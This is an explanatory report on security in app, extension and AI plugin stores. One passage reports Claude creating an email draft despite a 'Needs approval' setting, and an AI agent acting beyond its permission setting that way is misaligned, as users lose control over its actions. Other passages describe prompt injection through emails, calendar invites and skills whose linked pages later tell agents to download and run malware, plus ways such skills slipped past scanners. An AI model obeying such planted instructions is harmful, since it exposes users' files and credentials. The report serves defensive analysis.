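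OpenAI's requirement is easy for a company to meet, but it may put off some of the people who made custom GPTs. A teacher who shares a free vocabulary tutor might not bother with verification. Someone who offers advice on leaving a violent partner, or on avoiding censorship, may have good reason not to give their name to any company. A creator who verifies privately and publishes under a pseudonym avoids public exposure, but has to trust the store to keep the record safe and may still be identifiable if a government demands that record.

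The risk from such assistants also varies. A vocabulary tutor with no tools can give wrong answers, but it can't send anyone's files to a stranger. OpenAI requires verification for every plugin, even those made only of skills. Google's hobbyist accounts suggest a compromise in which unverified creators could publish to a small audience but would have to prove their identity before reaching a larger one. A store could enforce this more easily for assistants that run on its own servers, because it can count their users itself. The limit would have to apply to the total users of all a creator's assistants, and the store would need similarity checks to link accounts, since an attacker could otherwise publish 85 copies with 50 users each.

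## Limiting what a listed item can do

Screening, testing and identity checks all let some harmful items through. A store can still reduce the harm those items do by restricting what any listed item can reach, which engineers call containment. A torch app that can't open the user's contacts can't steal them, even if reviewers missed that its creator wanted to. Containment also helps when the creator is honest but somebody else takes control of the item, for example by prompt injection.

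### Sandboxes and permissions

On a phone, each app runs in a sandbox, a closed-off area with its own files, and can't normally read the data of other apps. The Berkeley dissertation *Towards Comprehensible and Effective Permission Systems* describes apps as "unprivileged by default", meaning they have to request access to anything sensitive. On Android, for instance, reading the contacts and sending text messages require separate permissions. If an app lacks the permission, the operating system refuses the request. Developers list the permissions in a file inside the package, so reviewers can compare the list with the app's purpose.

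Early Android showed users all the permissions an app requested before installation, and they could only accept everything or cancel. iPhones since 2012 and Android phones since 2015 have asked for permission while the app is running, usually when it first needs the access, so the user can refuse one request and keep the app.

A browser extension declares its permissions in a file called the manifest. Some permissions are narrow, such as running on one shop's website. But an extension can also ask for `<all_urls>`, which covers practically every page the user visits, and Chrome then warns that the extension can read and change the user's data on all websites. A grammar checker has a good reason to ask for this, because people write on all kinds of sites, but the permission also exposes their webmail, bank statements and test results. The browser's sandbox still keeps the extension away from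 most files on the computer, but many people now keep little of value in those files.

### Whether people read the prompts

Permissions protect people only if somebody refuses the unreasonable requests. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) tested whether users of early Android did so, through an online survey of 308 users and a laboratory study of 25 others. In both groups, 17% paid attention to permissions while installing an app. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allow, and 42% of the laboratory participants didn't know that permissions existed.

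The questions were demanding. One tested whether people knew that permission to read a calendar doesn't include permission to edit it. Respondents also received a free song for finishing, so some may have hurried. The laboratory participants did better, but only 24% of them showed a competent understanding. Most survey respondents said they had once cancelled an installation because of permissions, but only 20% of the laboratory participants could describe doing so in detail. Felt and colleagues suggested that this attentive minority might protect everyone else by writing reviews.

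Prompts during use work better in one respect, because people notice when a request seems out of place. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) recorded the decisions that 1,719 people in ten countries and territories made on their own phones over 30 days. Participants were more than twice as likely to deny a request they hadn't expected, even after the researchers controlled for other factors. Most requests presumably don't seem out of place, since the 157 participants in an earlier study, *Exploring decision making with android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017), accepted 84% of theirs.

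The prompts are much worse at telling people what they are agreeing to. In Shen, Wei and colleagues' *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* (2021), only 6.1% of respondents could work out the full scope of the permissions from the system's wording. A request to "make and manage phone calls", for example, also let an Android app read the phone's unique identification number. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (2026) uses the term "capability drift" for the gap between what users think they approved and what an app can later do. Users also have little say over what their data is used for. *The Design of the User Interfaces for Privacy Enhancements for Android* (2021) points out that an app with permission to use some data can use it for several purposes. A location shared for a weather forecast may also help to target advertisements.

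*SCOPE* (2026) reports that Android writes the text of these prompts and developers can't change it. Google recommends that apps first explain their reasons on a separate screen. In Cao and colleagues' data, users denied 15.4% of requests without an explanation and 7.1% of those with one. Part of this difference may come from how denials were counted, because someone who declines on the app's own screen never reaches the system's prompt. An earlier analysis of about 83,000 Android apps, which Cao and colleagues cite, found that a significant proportion of the explanations gave an incorrect purpose. A dishonest developer can therefore use an explanation to make refusal less likely.

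### What the platforms changed

Asking for permissions during use was the main response to findings like these, but the change took years to reach everyone. Android continued to support apps built for older versions and gave them all their permissions at installation. Three years after the change, Shen, Wei and colleagues found that 61.8% of 4,636 Android users still had at least one such app. Of 180 Android users they surveyed, 38% wrongly expected these apps to ask during use.

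Later versions of Android let users grant some permissions for one occasion only, and automatically withdraw permissions from apps unused for months. Android and iPhones also offer a photo picker, which gives an app only the pictures the user chooses, so the app doesn't need permission to see the rest. Felt and colleagues describe an early proposal of this kind, in which an action the user would take anyway also grants the access. This avoids asking people to judge a warning, which they do badly.

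AI agents have brought the older problem back, because an agent may ask for approval dozens of times in an afternoon. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in a test reported by Hyrax, a software blog, people reviewing Claude Code's actions stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while an automated classifier stopped 89%. The human reviewers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

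In August 2026 Anthropic made automated review the default on most of its plans. The published comparison supports that decision, though Anthropic was testing its own product, and a detection rate doesn't show how many harmless commands the classifier blocks. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans. Users seem to read the plans but approve individual commands with little attention, so a store might do better to ask for approval rarely and about larger steps.

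### Extensions, editor plugins and skills

In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the protections around agent skills with those in two older markets, browser extensions and code editor plugins.

| | Browser extensions | Editor plugins | Agent skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in a sandbox | Yes | Partly | No |
| Mandatory review | Yes (Chrome Web Store) | No | No |
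| Permissions | Declared in a manifest | Limited | None |
| Code signing | Yes | No | No |
| Reported vulnerability rate | 5–8% | 5.6% | 26.1% |

Code signing adds a digital signature to a package so that any later change can be detected. Liu and colleagues recommend that agent platforms follow the current Chrome extension format, which limits what extensions can access and bans code fetched from elsewhere.

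The table is a rough guide. Another table in the same paper describes editor plugins as having full rights to run code and moderate vetting, which is hard to reconcile with a partial sandbox and no mandatory review. The "None" for skills also needs qualifying, because the paper's example of a skill lists permissions to read files and run commands. Li and colleagues explain that the skill format doesn't require the agent to enforce the permissions a skill declares.

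Whether a skill runs in a sandbox depends on the product that runs it. According to Li and colleagues, the same skill runs in isolation when a developer uses it through Anthropic's programming interface, but with the user's full permissions under Claude Code, which now offers isolation as an option. Even with a sandbox, it is hard to tell whether the limits are tight enough, because the skill never had to declare what access it needs. The ChatGPT plugins of 2023 were stricter in this respect. Each came with a fixed list of the requests it could make, and its code ran on the provider's server, not the user's computer.

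The 26.1% comes from an automated scan of 31,132 skills that Liu and colleagues collected from skills.rest and SkillsMP in December 2025. Using a broad definition of vulnerability, they flagged 8,126 skills as having at least one. About half of these (12.8% of all skills) had only low-severity problems, such as relying on outside software without specifying an exact version. Another 8.1% of all skills had medium-severity problems, and 5.2% had patterns that the researchers thought strongly suggested malice.

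Even that last figure is not a count of malicious skills. The researchers read the 87 riskiest skills and found clear signs of malicious intent in 23. The scan also flagged 67.4% of skills designed for security testing, though about two-thirds of those the researchers checked by hand looked legitimate. On 200 hand-labelled skills, 86.7% of the scanner's flags were correct, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. The researchers describe the 26.1% as skills "warranting review".

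The rates in the table's last row come from studies that use different definitions, so they don't show that skills are four or five times as dangerous as extensions. Counting only high-severity skills would give 5.2%, about the same as the other two markets, but that comparison wouldn't be sound either.

For containment, it matters more that 88.5% of the skills had no scripts. Skills with scripts were more often vulnerable (40.6%, against 24.2% of those without), but they were so few that roughly four in five of the flagged skills consisted only of text. Sandboxing scripts wouldn't affect those skills, because their instructions work through whatever tools the agent already has. A store or agent company therefore has to restrict the agent's tools as well.

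### OpenAI's tool labels

A plugin's MCP server gives the model tools, and OpenAI requires the creator to label each one with three true-or-false values. "Read-only" is true if the tool only looks things up or calculates, and false if it changes anything, including by sending an email. "Destructive" is true if the tool could do something irreversible, such as deleting a file or making a payment. "Open-world" is true if the tool interacts with the public internet or arbitrary recipients, and may be false if the tool is confined to one private account.

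The labels come from the Model Context Protocol, where they are optional. An unlabelled tool is assumed to be able to change things, destroy things and reach the outside world, although the Model Context Protocol project (2026) says that products vary in how strictly they apply these cautious defaults. Products most commonly use the labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. For example, a product might let an agent search for files without asking, but show a warning before the agent deletes any.

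A label is only a promise by the creator. The protocol's maintainers note that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. One of the protocol's creators, Justin Spahr-Summers, asked during its design how a product could use a label it can't trust. The eventual compromise was to call the labels hints and tell products to distrust those from untrusted servers. In practice, most products trust any server the user has installed.

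OpenAI checks the labels and lists a mismatch between label and behaviour among its common reasons for rejecting a plugin. But according to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, it keeps a copy of the tool's definition, not the server's program, and each request goes to the creator's live server. OpenAI's guidelines state that the labels "do not grant permission". A barrier has to work even if the creator is lying. Examples include a sandbox, a block on network connections or an account that the server has no key to.

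OpenAI also limits the data a plugin may collect. A tool should request only what its task requires, and may not request the whole conversation or the user's exact location. Plugins may not collect payment card details, protected health information, government identity numbers or passwords. Tools should return only data relevant to the request.

Some of these rules are easier to enforce than the labels. OpenAI runs the model that fills in a tool's fields, and a reviewer can see from the tool's definition that a weather tool has no field for a home address. A free-text field is harder to police because the model could put almost anything in it.

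Labels on single tools also don't show dangers that arise from combinations. The protocol's maintainers cite the programmer Simon Willison, who calls the combination of three abilities the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. For example, a prompt injection in a calendar invitation can make an agent with all three send private files to the attacker. The abilities may come from three different plugins, each harmless alone. A store that reviews plugins one at a time won't detect the combination, but the product where the user has installed them can.

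### Who controls an agent's permissions

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 papers and systems that propose ways for users to set an agent's permissions, and identified three main aims. Twelve proposals aim to reduce users' effort, for example by letting them write rules in ordinary language. Eleven define the rules in a mathematically precise form. Twelve enforce them with ordinary program code or the user's own decision, instead of asking a language model to judge each action. None fully achieves all three aims. One that comes close, PRUDENTIA, relies on asking the user often, which brings back the problem of too many prompts. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

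The researchers also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, using a Gmail account or a folder of files created for the purpose. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval every time it took an action that needed permission, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. By contrast, ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a web browser on a remote computer, had no permission settings for that browser and used Gmail without asking.

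Claude let users set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, it still created an email draft without asking. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. Claude explained that it had inferred permission from the request, though a model's account of its own behaviour isn't strong evidence. An unsent draft does little harm, but it is worrying that the setting didn't work as labelled and that users could only be sure of stopping the tool by blocking it.

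Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, kept its access to a folder whenever the user reopened an old session, and the researchers found no way to withdraw that access within the app. OpenAI's Codex had a clearly marked setting for automated review, but it was off by default and applied to either every tool in a session or none. Some of this behaviour may have changed since, but as of mid-2026 a store couldn't assume that an agent would ask before using a listed tool, even if the tool's labels were correct.

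### A recipe assistant that asks for email access

A plugin that suggests dinners based on what its user has recently bought might ask for access to the user's email to find supermarket receipts. The plugin's creator runs the MCP server and may not be honest.

A phone app's sandbox would keep it out of the mail app, so to reach the user's email, it would have to send them to the mail provider's sign-in page. A browser extension with access to all websites could read the user's webmail without mentioning email. An assistant's plugin also needs the sign-in page. Once the user agrees, the provider gives the plugin creator's server an access token for the mailbox and enforces the token's limits. If the token only permits reading, neither a dishonest creator nor a model manipulated by a stranger can use it to send or delete anything.

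OpenAI then reviews the plugin under guidelines that limit its permission requests to what it needs to function. A reviewer could reasonably object that people can upload a receipt themselves. A reviewer might also refuse the plugin under the ban on collecting passwords and login codes, since most mailboxes contain some. The rule against unofficial connectors probably doesn't apply, because email isn't the plugin's main purpose.

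Suppose the reviewer accepts the receipts feature. The creator can truthfully label the tool as read-only and not destructive, and can set the open-world label to false because the tool is confined to one private account. Even with all three labels correct, the tool may read every message in the mailbox. Those messages may contain hostile instructions, since anyone can send an email to the account. The protocol's maintainers advise treating all external content as untrusted. Several proposals would add labels for tools that return such content, but they were still drafts or at an early stage in March 2026.

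The user probably won't refuse, because somebody who installed the plugin for its receipts feature expects the request. The instinct that protected people in Cao and colleagues' study therefore doesn't apply, and a friendly explanation makes refusal even less likely. ChatGPT may then ask for approval each time it uses the tool, but those prompts cover only what ChatGPT does. The creator's server has its own key and can read the mailbox when no conversation is taking place, without triggering a prompt.

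An honest creator's plugin can also leak private data. A stranger could send an email that looks like a receipt but contains instructions for the model to copy the latest message from the user's bank into its next recipe search. If that search goes to an outside website, the website receives the bank message, even though no tool can send email. ChatGPT could prevent this by blocking outside searches once the model has accessed the mailbox in a conversation, but users would then find fewer recipes.

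The safest arrangement resembles the photo picker. ChatGPT would search the mailbox through its own Gmail connection, show the user the receipts it found, and pass the plugin only the ones the user selected. The plugin's creator would have no access to the mailbox, so a dishonest creator would learn only what is printed on those few supermarket receipts.

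## Controlling changes after approval

A store approves an item as it stands on the day of the review, but people may use it for years, and it can change in that time. The creator of the recipe plugin could upload new instructions or sell the plugin, or an attacker could get into the creator's account. A cookery website the plugin consults could start serving something harmful. OpenAI could also replace the model, and the plugin might behave differently even though its creator had changed nothing.

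App and extension stores have dealt with dishonest updates, new owners and outside content for years. Their experience is much less helpful when an assistant's underlying model changes.

### Apps that change after review

Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps in 2025 for changing after approval. They had passed review as ordinary games or utilities, such as puzzle and calculator apps, and Apple says the developers then modified them to commit financial fraud. Apple (2025) reported just over 17,000 bait-and-switch removals for 2024, so the number more than tripled in a year. Over the same period, rejections for hidden or undocumented features fell from over 43,000 to over 22,000.

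Fraudsters may have learned to submit a clean app and change it later, instead of hiding the harmful part in the package, where a reviewer might find it. But better detection or a few large campaigns would also raise the number of removals. Apple's announcement doesn't include how long the 59,000 apps were available or how many people used them, so it is hard to tell how much harm they did before they were removed.

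### New owners and stolen accounts

Someone who buys a browser extension can send updates to its existing users. QuickLens, an extension for searching the screen with Google Lens, had about 7,000 users and had held a "featured" badge in the Chrome Web Store. It reportedly changed owners in early February 2026, and its users received a malicious update on 17 February, according to TechRepublic's *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Deliver Malware, Steal Crypto Wallets*. The update stripped security protections from the pages they visited and tried to steal cryptocurrency. The Hacker News (2026) reported that ShotBird, a screenshot extension originally from the same developer, had also become malicious after an apparent sale. ShotBird had 800 users and was still in the store when the article appeared in March.

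When a product is sold, its ratings, badges and user permissions date from the old owner, so they are not evidence about the new one. A store could treat the transfer like a new submission by verifying the buyer, withdrawing any badge and having a person read the next update. This only works if the store learns of the sale, which it may not if the seller just hands over the password, because the account looks the same as before.

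Attackers can also take over an account without buying it. On 24 December 2024 an employee of Cyberhaven, a data-security company, clicked a link in a fraudulent email sent to the company's public support address. The link led to a genuine Google page, where the employee authorised an application called "Privacy Policy Extension", which let the attacker publish in the Chrome Web Store. The attacker didn't need the password, and Google never requested the second login step that the account required. Cyberhaven (2024) reported that the attacker copied the company's clean extension, altered one file, added another and submitted the result, which passed the store's usual review.

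The malicious version was active for just over 25 hours, from 1:32 a.m. UTC on Christmas Day to 2:50 a.m. the next day, according to *Cyberhaven’s Chrome extension security incident and what we’re doing about it* (Ting, 2024). Cyberhaven's staff noticed it after 22 hours and removed it from the store within another hour. Techzine reported that automatic updates spread it to about 400,000 users. Cyberhaven says only a portion of its customers received it, so 400,000 may be closer to the extension's total number of users. The wider campaign compromised at least 36 extensions with about 2.6 million users in total (UAE Cyber Security Council, 2025).

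Checking the publisher's identity wouldn't have helped, because the attacker was using a real company's account. Cyberhaven found that the attacker had not obtained its code-signing keys, so a store that accepted only updates signed with the company's key would probably have refused the attacker's update. Signatures don't help when an extension is sold, because the seller hands over the key too.

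A store can also release updates gradually. If only 5% of the 400,000 users had received the new version on the first day, at most 20,000 would have had it before Cyberhaven noticed. But gradual release would also slow urgent repairs, such as Cyberhaven's clean replacement, which reached customers through the same automatic updates as the malicious version.

### What Chrome's ban on outside code covers

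Extensions used to be able to load and run code from any website. A developer could submit a harmless package and later change the code on the website without sending the store anything to review. Google's *Manifest V3* explains that the company ended this practice with Manifest V3, the current extension format, because unreviewed code could run in extensions. Everything the browser executes must now be inside the package, with a few exceptions.

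The rule also bans some obvious workarounds. Under Google's *Additional Requirements for Manifest V3*, an extension may not include an interpreter that runs complex commands fetched from a server, even if they arrive as data. Reviewers may reject an extension if they can't determine everything it does. The rule applies to Google's own software too. Some developers broke it by using Firebase, a Google library that loaded outside code for logging users in, and Google's *Deal with remote hosted code violations* tells them to remove or reconfigure the library.

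Some exceptions are narrow, such as the one that lets an extension run outside code through Chrome's debugging tools, where the user sees a warning bar across the window. A bigger gap is that extensions may still fetch data, including a configuration file that controls which features are on. Google's *Improving security in Manifest V3* suggests such files as an alternative to outside code. A developer can therefore include a feature in the package, leave it off during review and turn it on later.

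The Cyberhaven attack used a configuration file in much this way. The package contained general code for collecting data from a website, and the attacker's server supplied the website's name (Facebook, in the cases the company analysed) and the address to send the data to. A careful reviewer could have seen that the extension collected data, but not which site it would target.

Manifest V3 requires any new code to go through the store, which then has a copy of each version and can compare it with the last one. This is an improvement on programs that can change without the store's knowledge, but it doesn't prevent malicious updates. The Cyberhaven case shows that a reviewer can still miss a small addition to a trusted product.

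### Skills that point somewhere else

Google's rule relies on the difference between code, which the browser runs, and data, which it only reads or displays. This difference is less clear for AI agents, because an agent may carry out the steps described in a page of documentation. A language model is in effect an interpreter that runs commands fetched as data. Google prohibits such interpreters in extensions, but an assistant can't work without a language model.

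In June 2026 the security firm AIR published a test of this weakness. AIR wrote a skill for building web pages with a Google design tool and submitted it to a popular collection of 156 skills, whose maintainers accepted it after a few days. The skill contained no setup steps and referred the agent to an outside page that AIR controlled. At first the page led to the tool's genuine documentation, and every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe. After people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page to include instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script was harmless and only sent AIR the user's email address.

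AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts. The Hacker News (2026) points out that nobody has confirmed this figure and that AIR was about to launch its own skill marketplace. The bypass worked regardless of how many agents the skill reached, because the scanners examined only the submitted files, which never contained the harmful text. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, likewise attributes the bypass to a link that its owner could rewrite at any time.

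A real attack, the July campaign that Li and colleagues cited, followed within weeks. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs it day by day. On 2 July someone copied the public code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into an account with a similar name. By 5 July the copied skills were listed on Skills.sh, the registry run by the cloud company Vercel, and one of them already showed 2,264 installs. The skills were still identical to the originals. On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide with instructions for agents to download and run a program that collected passwords and access keys from developers' computers.

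The guide was in a secondary file that an agent would open only when it had to install Paperclip, and the main files still described ordinary tasks. Six of the skills had a combined 46,600 installs on that day's trending list. By the time Vercel removed them on 2 August, within 12 hours of Zenity's report, the total had passed 1.7 million. One user may account for many of these installs because the skills referred to one another.

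Most of the installs therefore seem to have come after the skills turned malicious. The clean period helped them get established, but another scan on 12 July could still have prevented much of the harm. It might well have caught the change, since scanners commonly look for instructions to download a program and immediately run it. The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the Python code registry, in July. Outside researchers identified one in under two hours and the other within an hour, whereas the skills stayed up for three weeks. Far more people look for malware on PyPI, which probably explains part of the difference.

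A registry could have stopped the Paperclip copies by distributing a fixed copy of the files it had checked and treating any change as a new submission. This wouldn't have stopped AIR's skill, whose files never changed. To catch that, a registry would need to check the linked pages regularly, but a dishonest owner can show the scanner one page and agents another. A registry could also forbid skills from sending agents to outside pages for instructions, as Google forbids outside code. But the example skill in OpenAI's own documentation does little except send the model to a documentation server. A workable rule might allow links to sites the skill's creator doesn't control, such as the official manual of a well-known product, and require everything else to be in the package.

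### How OpenAI handles changes to plugins

OpenAI handles changes to a plugin's files differently from changes to the tools on the plugin's MCP server. For files, it does roughly what Chrome does. To change a skill, an icon or the description, a creator uploads a complete new package, which goes through its own checks and review. The approved version stays in the directory until the creator publishes the new one.

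Changes to an MCP server don't need an upload. OpenAI scans each server daily and compares each tool's definition (its name, its description and the fields it accepts and returns) with the approved one. Creators can also request an immediate scan.

Suppose the creator of a note-searching plugin rewrites the description of its search tool, adds a tool for deleting notes and removes one for printing them. The scan evaluates each tool separately. If the new description passes the automated checks, it goes live without anyone at OpenAI having to read it. If the checks flag it, OpenAI holds the update and ChatGPT keeps using the old description. The deletion tool stays unavailable until it is approved, and the printing tool disappears after the scan. The creator can correct a flagged tool or appeal to the review team, but must keep the server compatible with the old definitions in the meantime.

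| What changes | What OpenAI does | When users get it |
|---|---|---|
| Skills, icons or listing text | Checks and reviews a new package | After approval, when the creator publishes |
| The definition of an existing tool | Scans it automatically | After it passes; the old definition stays live until then |
| A new tool | Scans it automatically | After approval |
| The server's address | Requires the creator to contact support | After support makes the change |
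| The program behind an existing tool | Has no new definition to examine | Immediately |

Keeping the old definition live is sensible. A common worry about MCP servers is that a creator could get a harmless description approved and later add hidden instructions for the model to read. Under OpenAI's procedure, the model doesn't receive the new text until it has passed the checks, so a day's delay between scans does no harm. An honest creator also doesn't lose the whole plugin over one disputed sentence.

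The last row of the table is the weak point. Because OpenAI doesn't have the server's program, the creator can change what a tool does without changing its definition. The search tool could start sending a copy of every query to an advertising company. It could also return the right notes followed by an instruction for the model to ask the user for a password. In both cases, the definition and the scan result would be the same as on the day of approval. Someone who bought the server or broke into it could make the same changes.

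OpenAI could detect some of this by using the tools as well as reading their definitions. Creators of plugins with MCP servers already have to supply eight test cases, and OpenAI asks them to keep the test account and its sample data available for later reviews. OpenAI could repeat the eight tests every day, although its guide describes the daily scan only as a check on the tools and their definitions. Repeating them would reveal a tool that had stopped working or had started adding text to every user's answers. It wouldn't reveal the copies sent to the advertiser, which never pass through ChatGPT, or a server that behaves well only for the test account.

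### When the store replaces the model

In the cases so far, someone outside the store made the change, but the store operator can also change every assistant in its catalogue at once by replacing the model. When OpenAI retired several models in early 2026, it moved the GPTs that used them to the closest equivalent among GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). The notice doesn't mention retesting those GPTs.

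According to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*, a GPT's creator can recommend a model, but users may switch to another, and ChatGPT may choose a similar one if the recommended model isn't available to them. Creators lose this limited influence over the model when they convert a GPT into a plugin.

Creators have reported that identical assistants behave differently on different models. In *Custom GPT Actions not triggered on GPT-5.5 Instant*, one creator describes a GPT for analysing shares that must consult a database before it answers. The creator reports that, with the same instructions, database and question, the GPT did so on GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Thinking but not on GPT-5.4 Instant or GPT-5.5 Instant. On those last two models, it gave a fallback message that the creator had prepared. Without that message, users might have received share analysis from the model's memory, with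 nothing to show that the figures were old.

The creator who reported a fault after the release of GPT-5.6 later tested eight model settings, and only the one for GPT-5.3 Instant worked. But the cause may have been an interface redesign released at about the same time. Another user in that thread, *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response*, had the fault on the website but not in the Android app, which hadn't yet received the redesign. Creators can't easily tell which change caused a fault, because OpenAI controls both the model and the interface and can change them in the same week.

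Research on model upgrades supports this point, though it mostly concerns software companies rather than assistant stores. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a search result is relevant. Newer versions made some errors that older ones had not, and the number of these errors depended heavily on the prompt's wording. The paper concludes that treating a new version as a "drop-in" replacement is fundamentally flawed. In a small manual test of programming tasks, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that successive Claude models remained reliable on database and login functions but often changed the format of structured data. Such a change can disable an assistant that passes its output to another program.

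These studies tested whether the models could still perform their tasks and did not test compliance with a store's rules. But most of the violations that Rodriguez and colleagues found came from the underlying model, so replacing it could change whether thousands of assistants comply, all at once. A new model that refuses to write students' essays would make hundreds of homework GPTs compliant, while one that is more willing to play a romantic partner would lead to more violations.

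Phone makers usually give developers a test version of a new operating system months ahead, so that they can fix whatever breaks. An assistant's creator has fewer ways to fix problems, because they can usually change only the wording of the instructions. The creator of the share-analysis GPT had already written "MANDATORY" and "ALWAYS" into the tool's description, but it made no difference.

### What re-testing would require

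To check its assistants after a model change, a store needs earlier results for comparison. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of tests and running it whenever the model, the instructions or the reference documents change. The set would include the most important tasks and every past failure. The tests check for specific problems, such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal, so the new answers don't have to match the old ones word for word.

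The store would have to run each test several times. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) cites measurements in which single runs missed 42% of the test items whose results had reliably changed. Scores also depend on how strictly answers are marked. On an instruction-following test, the latest model change in that study lowered the score by 3.9 percentage points under strict marking but by only 0.04 under lenient marking. Most of the apparent decline was therefore presumably a matter of form, and the store would have to decide whether to count such changes.

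Suppose an assistant breaks a rule in 1% of its answers on the old model and 5% on the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the conventional 5% significance level, a store needs about 280 answers from each model. At the prices Rodriguez and colleagues paid, judging 280 answers would cost about 70 cents. A company of OpenAI's size could easily afford to do this for all of the roughly 159,000 GPTs active in early 2024, which would cost around $115,000 per model change, plus the cost of generating the answers.

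False alarms would be the larger problem. Even if the new model made no difference, up to about 4,000 of the 159,000 assistants could look significantly worse by chance. Retesting those with fresh answers from both models would leave about 100 for reviewers to read. But the retest would also miss some real cases, lowering the share the store detects from 80% to about 64%.

The store could save much of this work by first testing the new model on its own. If the plain model has started to write phishing emails, the operator can fix that once for everybody rather than finding it separately in thousands of assistants. The store could then concentrate on assistants whose instructions push the model towards a forbidden use, those with powerful tools, and those with the most users.

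A store also has to keep the judge the same, so it should use the old one to grade answers from both before and after an upgrade. The models in the relevance study were acting as judges, and their judgments changed from one version to the next. If a store upgrades its assistants and its judge in the same week, it can't tell which upgrade changed the results.

Stores would still have to decide what to do with an assistant that fails. Its creator may need time to rewrite the instructions. Tursio, a software company, took a couple of months to adapt its prompts to a new model the first time, and *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that a structured procedure cut this to a couple of weeks. A teacher who made a vocabulary tutor has no such procedure and may not notice the change. The store could leave the assistant on the old model for a while. This is technically possible for OpenAI, which kept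 offering software developers the models it retired from ChatGPT. OpenAI also chooses when to replace each model, so it could run the tests and send creators the failed answers several weeks before the switch.

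## Monitoring live listings and removing harmful ones

Reviews and re-tests miss some harmful items, and others become harmful after people have started using them. Somebody has to notice a problem and report it to the store, whose staff decide which reports to investigate first and whether to remove the item. Delisting stops new installations, but the store may also need to disable the copies people already have, tell those people what happened, and keep the creator from returning.

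Several of these steps failed in a recent case. AI Sidebar, a Chrome extension that puts a chatbot beside the web page, had over 300,000 installs and a 4.6-star rating. In December 2025 the security firm OX Security reported that the extension was copying users' conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek to outside servers. Google removed it on 14 January 2026. Netskope's *AI Sidebar Extension Monetizes Its Own Updates* (2026) reports that the extension was back within two weeks. Its operator had removed the spying code, but on 31 July added 21 lines that open a sales link whenever the extension updates or a user uninstalls it, which can earn the operator a commission. Netskope told Google before publishing its findings on 11 August, but the extension was still in the store two weeks later, with 200,000 users.

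### How long malware stays in the Chrome Web Store

*What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) uses ChromeStats, a daily archive of the store, to follow its extensions from July 2020 to February 2023 and Google's removals until May 2023. It examines 10,426 extensions that Google removed for malware, 15,404 that it removed for breaking store policy, and 184 with known vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit). Together these extensions had 346 million users, including 280 million for the malware. These totals count a person once for each extension they had installed, so the number of people was lower.

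Google removed malicious extensions an average of 380 days after their last update. One, TeleApp, lasted eight and a half years. The researchers treat these times as minimums because an extension may have been malicious before its last update. But many extensions could still load outside code in those years, so some may have turned malicious after their last update. The vulnerable versions had been in the store for an average of 1,248 days, and many were still there when the count ended.

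Google's *Staying Safe with Chrome Extensions* (2024) is much more reassuring, reporting that less than 1% of all installs from the store in 2024 included malware. Both figures can be right. The 280 million includes all the users the malicious extensions had when Google removed them, even those who had installed them years before. Google's percentage covers only installs from the first part of 2024, since Google published it in June. It also leaves out malware that Google had not yet found. If malicious extensions often stay in the store for a year, many of those installed that spring would still have been undetected.

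A small percentage can also be a large number of people. Chrome extensions had about 1.6 billion active users in 2023, and 1% of that is 16 million. But the size of the store can't explain the whole gap. The 280 million users over 34 months come to about 100 million a year, which would be under 1% of installs only if people installed extensions more than ten billion times a year. The rest must come from differences in what the figures count, and perhaps from an improvement by 2024.

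The 380 days can also be consistent with Google's older finding, by Jagpal and colleagues, that half of malware was gone within 25 minutes of its creation. ChromeStats visits the store only once a day, so most of that half would never appear in a study like Hsu's. Suppose attackers submit 1,000 malicious extensions, and Google removes 900 within an hour and the other 100 after a year. Researchers who see only those 100 will report that malware lasts a year on average.

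### The cost of a late removal

The average malicious extension in Hsu and colleagues' data had about 27,000 users when Google removed it. If it gained them at a steady rate over 380 days, about 71 people installed it each day. At *r* installs a day, an extension gains *rD* users in *D* days. Because the installs are spread evenly over that time, each user has the extension for *D*/2 days on average, and total exposure is *rD*²/2 user-days.

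| Days in the store | People who install it | User-days of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 500 | about 1,700 |
| 30 | about 2,100 | about 32,000 |
| 190 | about 13,500 | about 1.3 million |
| 380 | about 27,000 | about 5.1 million |

If users install a malicious extension at a constant rate and nobody uninstalls it, removing it in half the time halves the number of victims and cuts their total time of exposure to a quarter. The average number of users doesn't represent most malicious extensions, because a few very popular ones raised it. Only a quarter had more than 5,000 users.

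Users remain exposed after delisting if their installed copies keep running. With 27,000 users, another 190 days would add 5.1 million user-days of exposure, as much as the extension accumulated during its whole time in the store.

### Ratings and complaints

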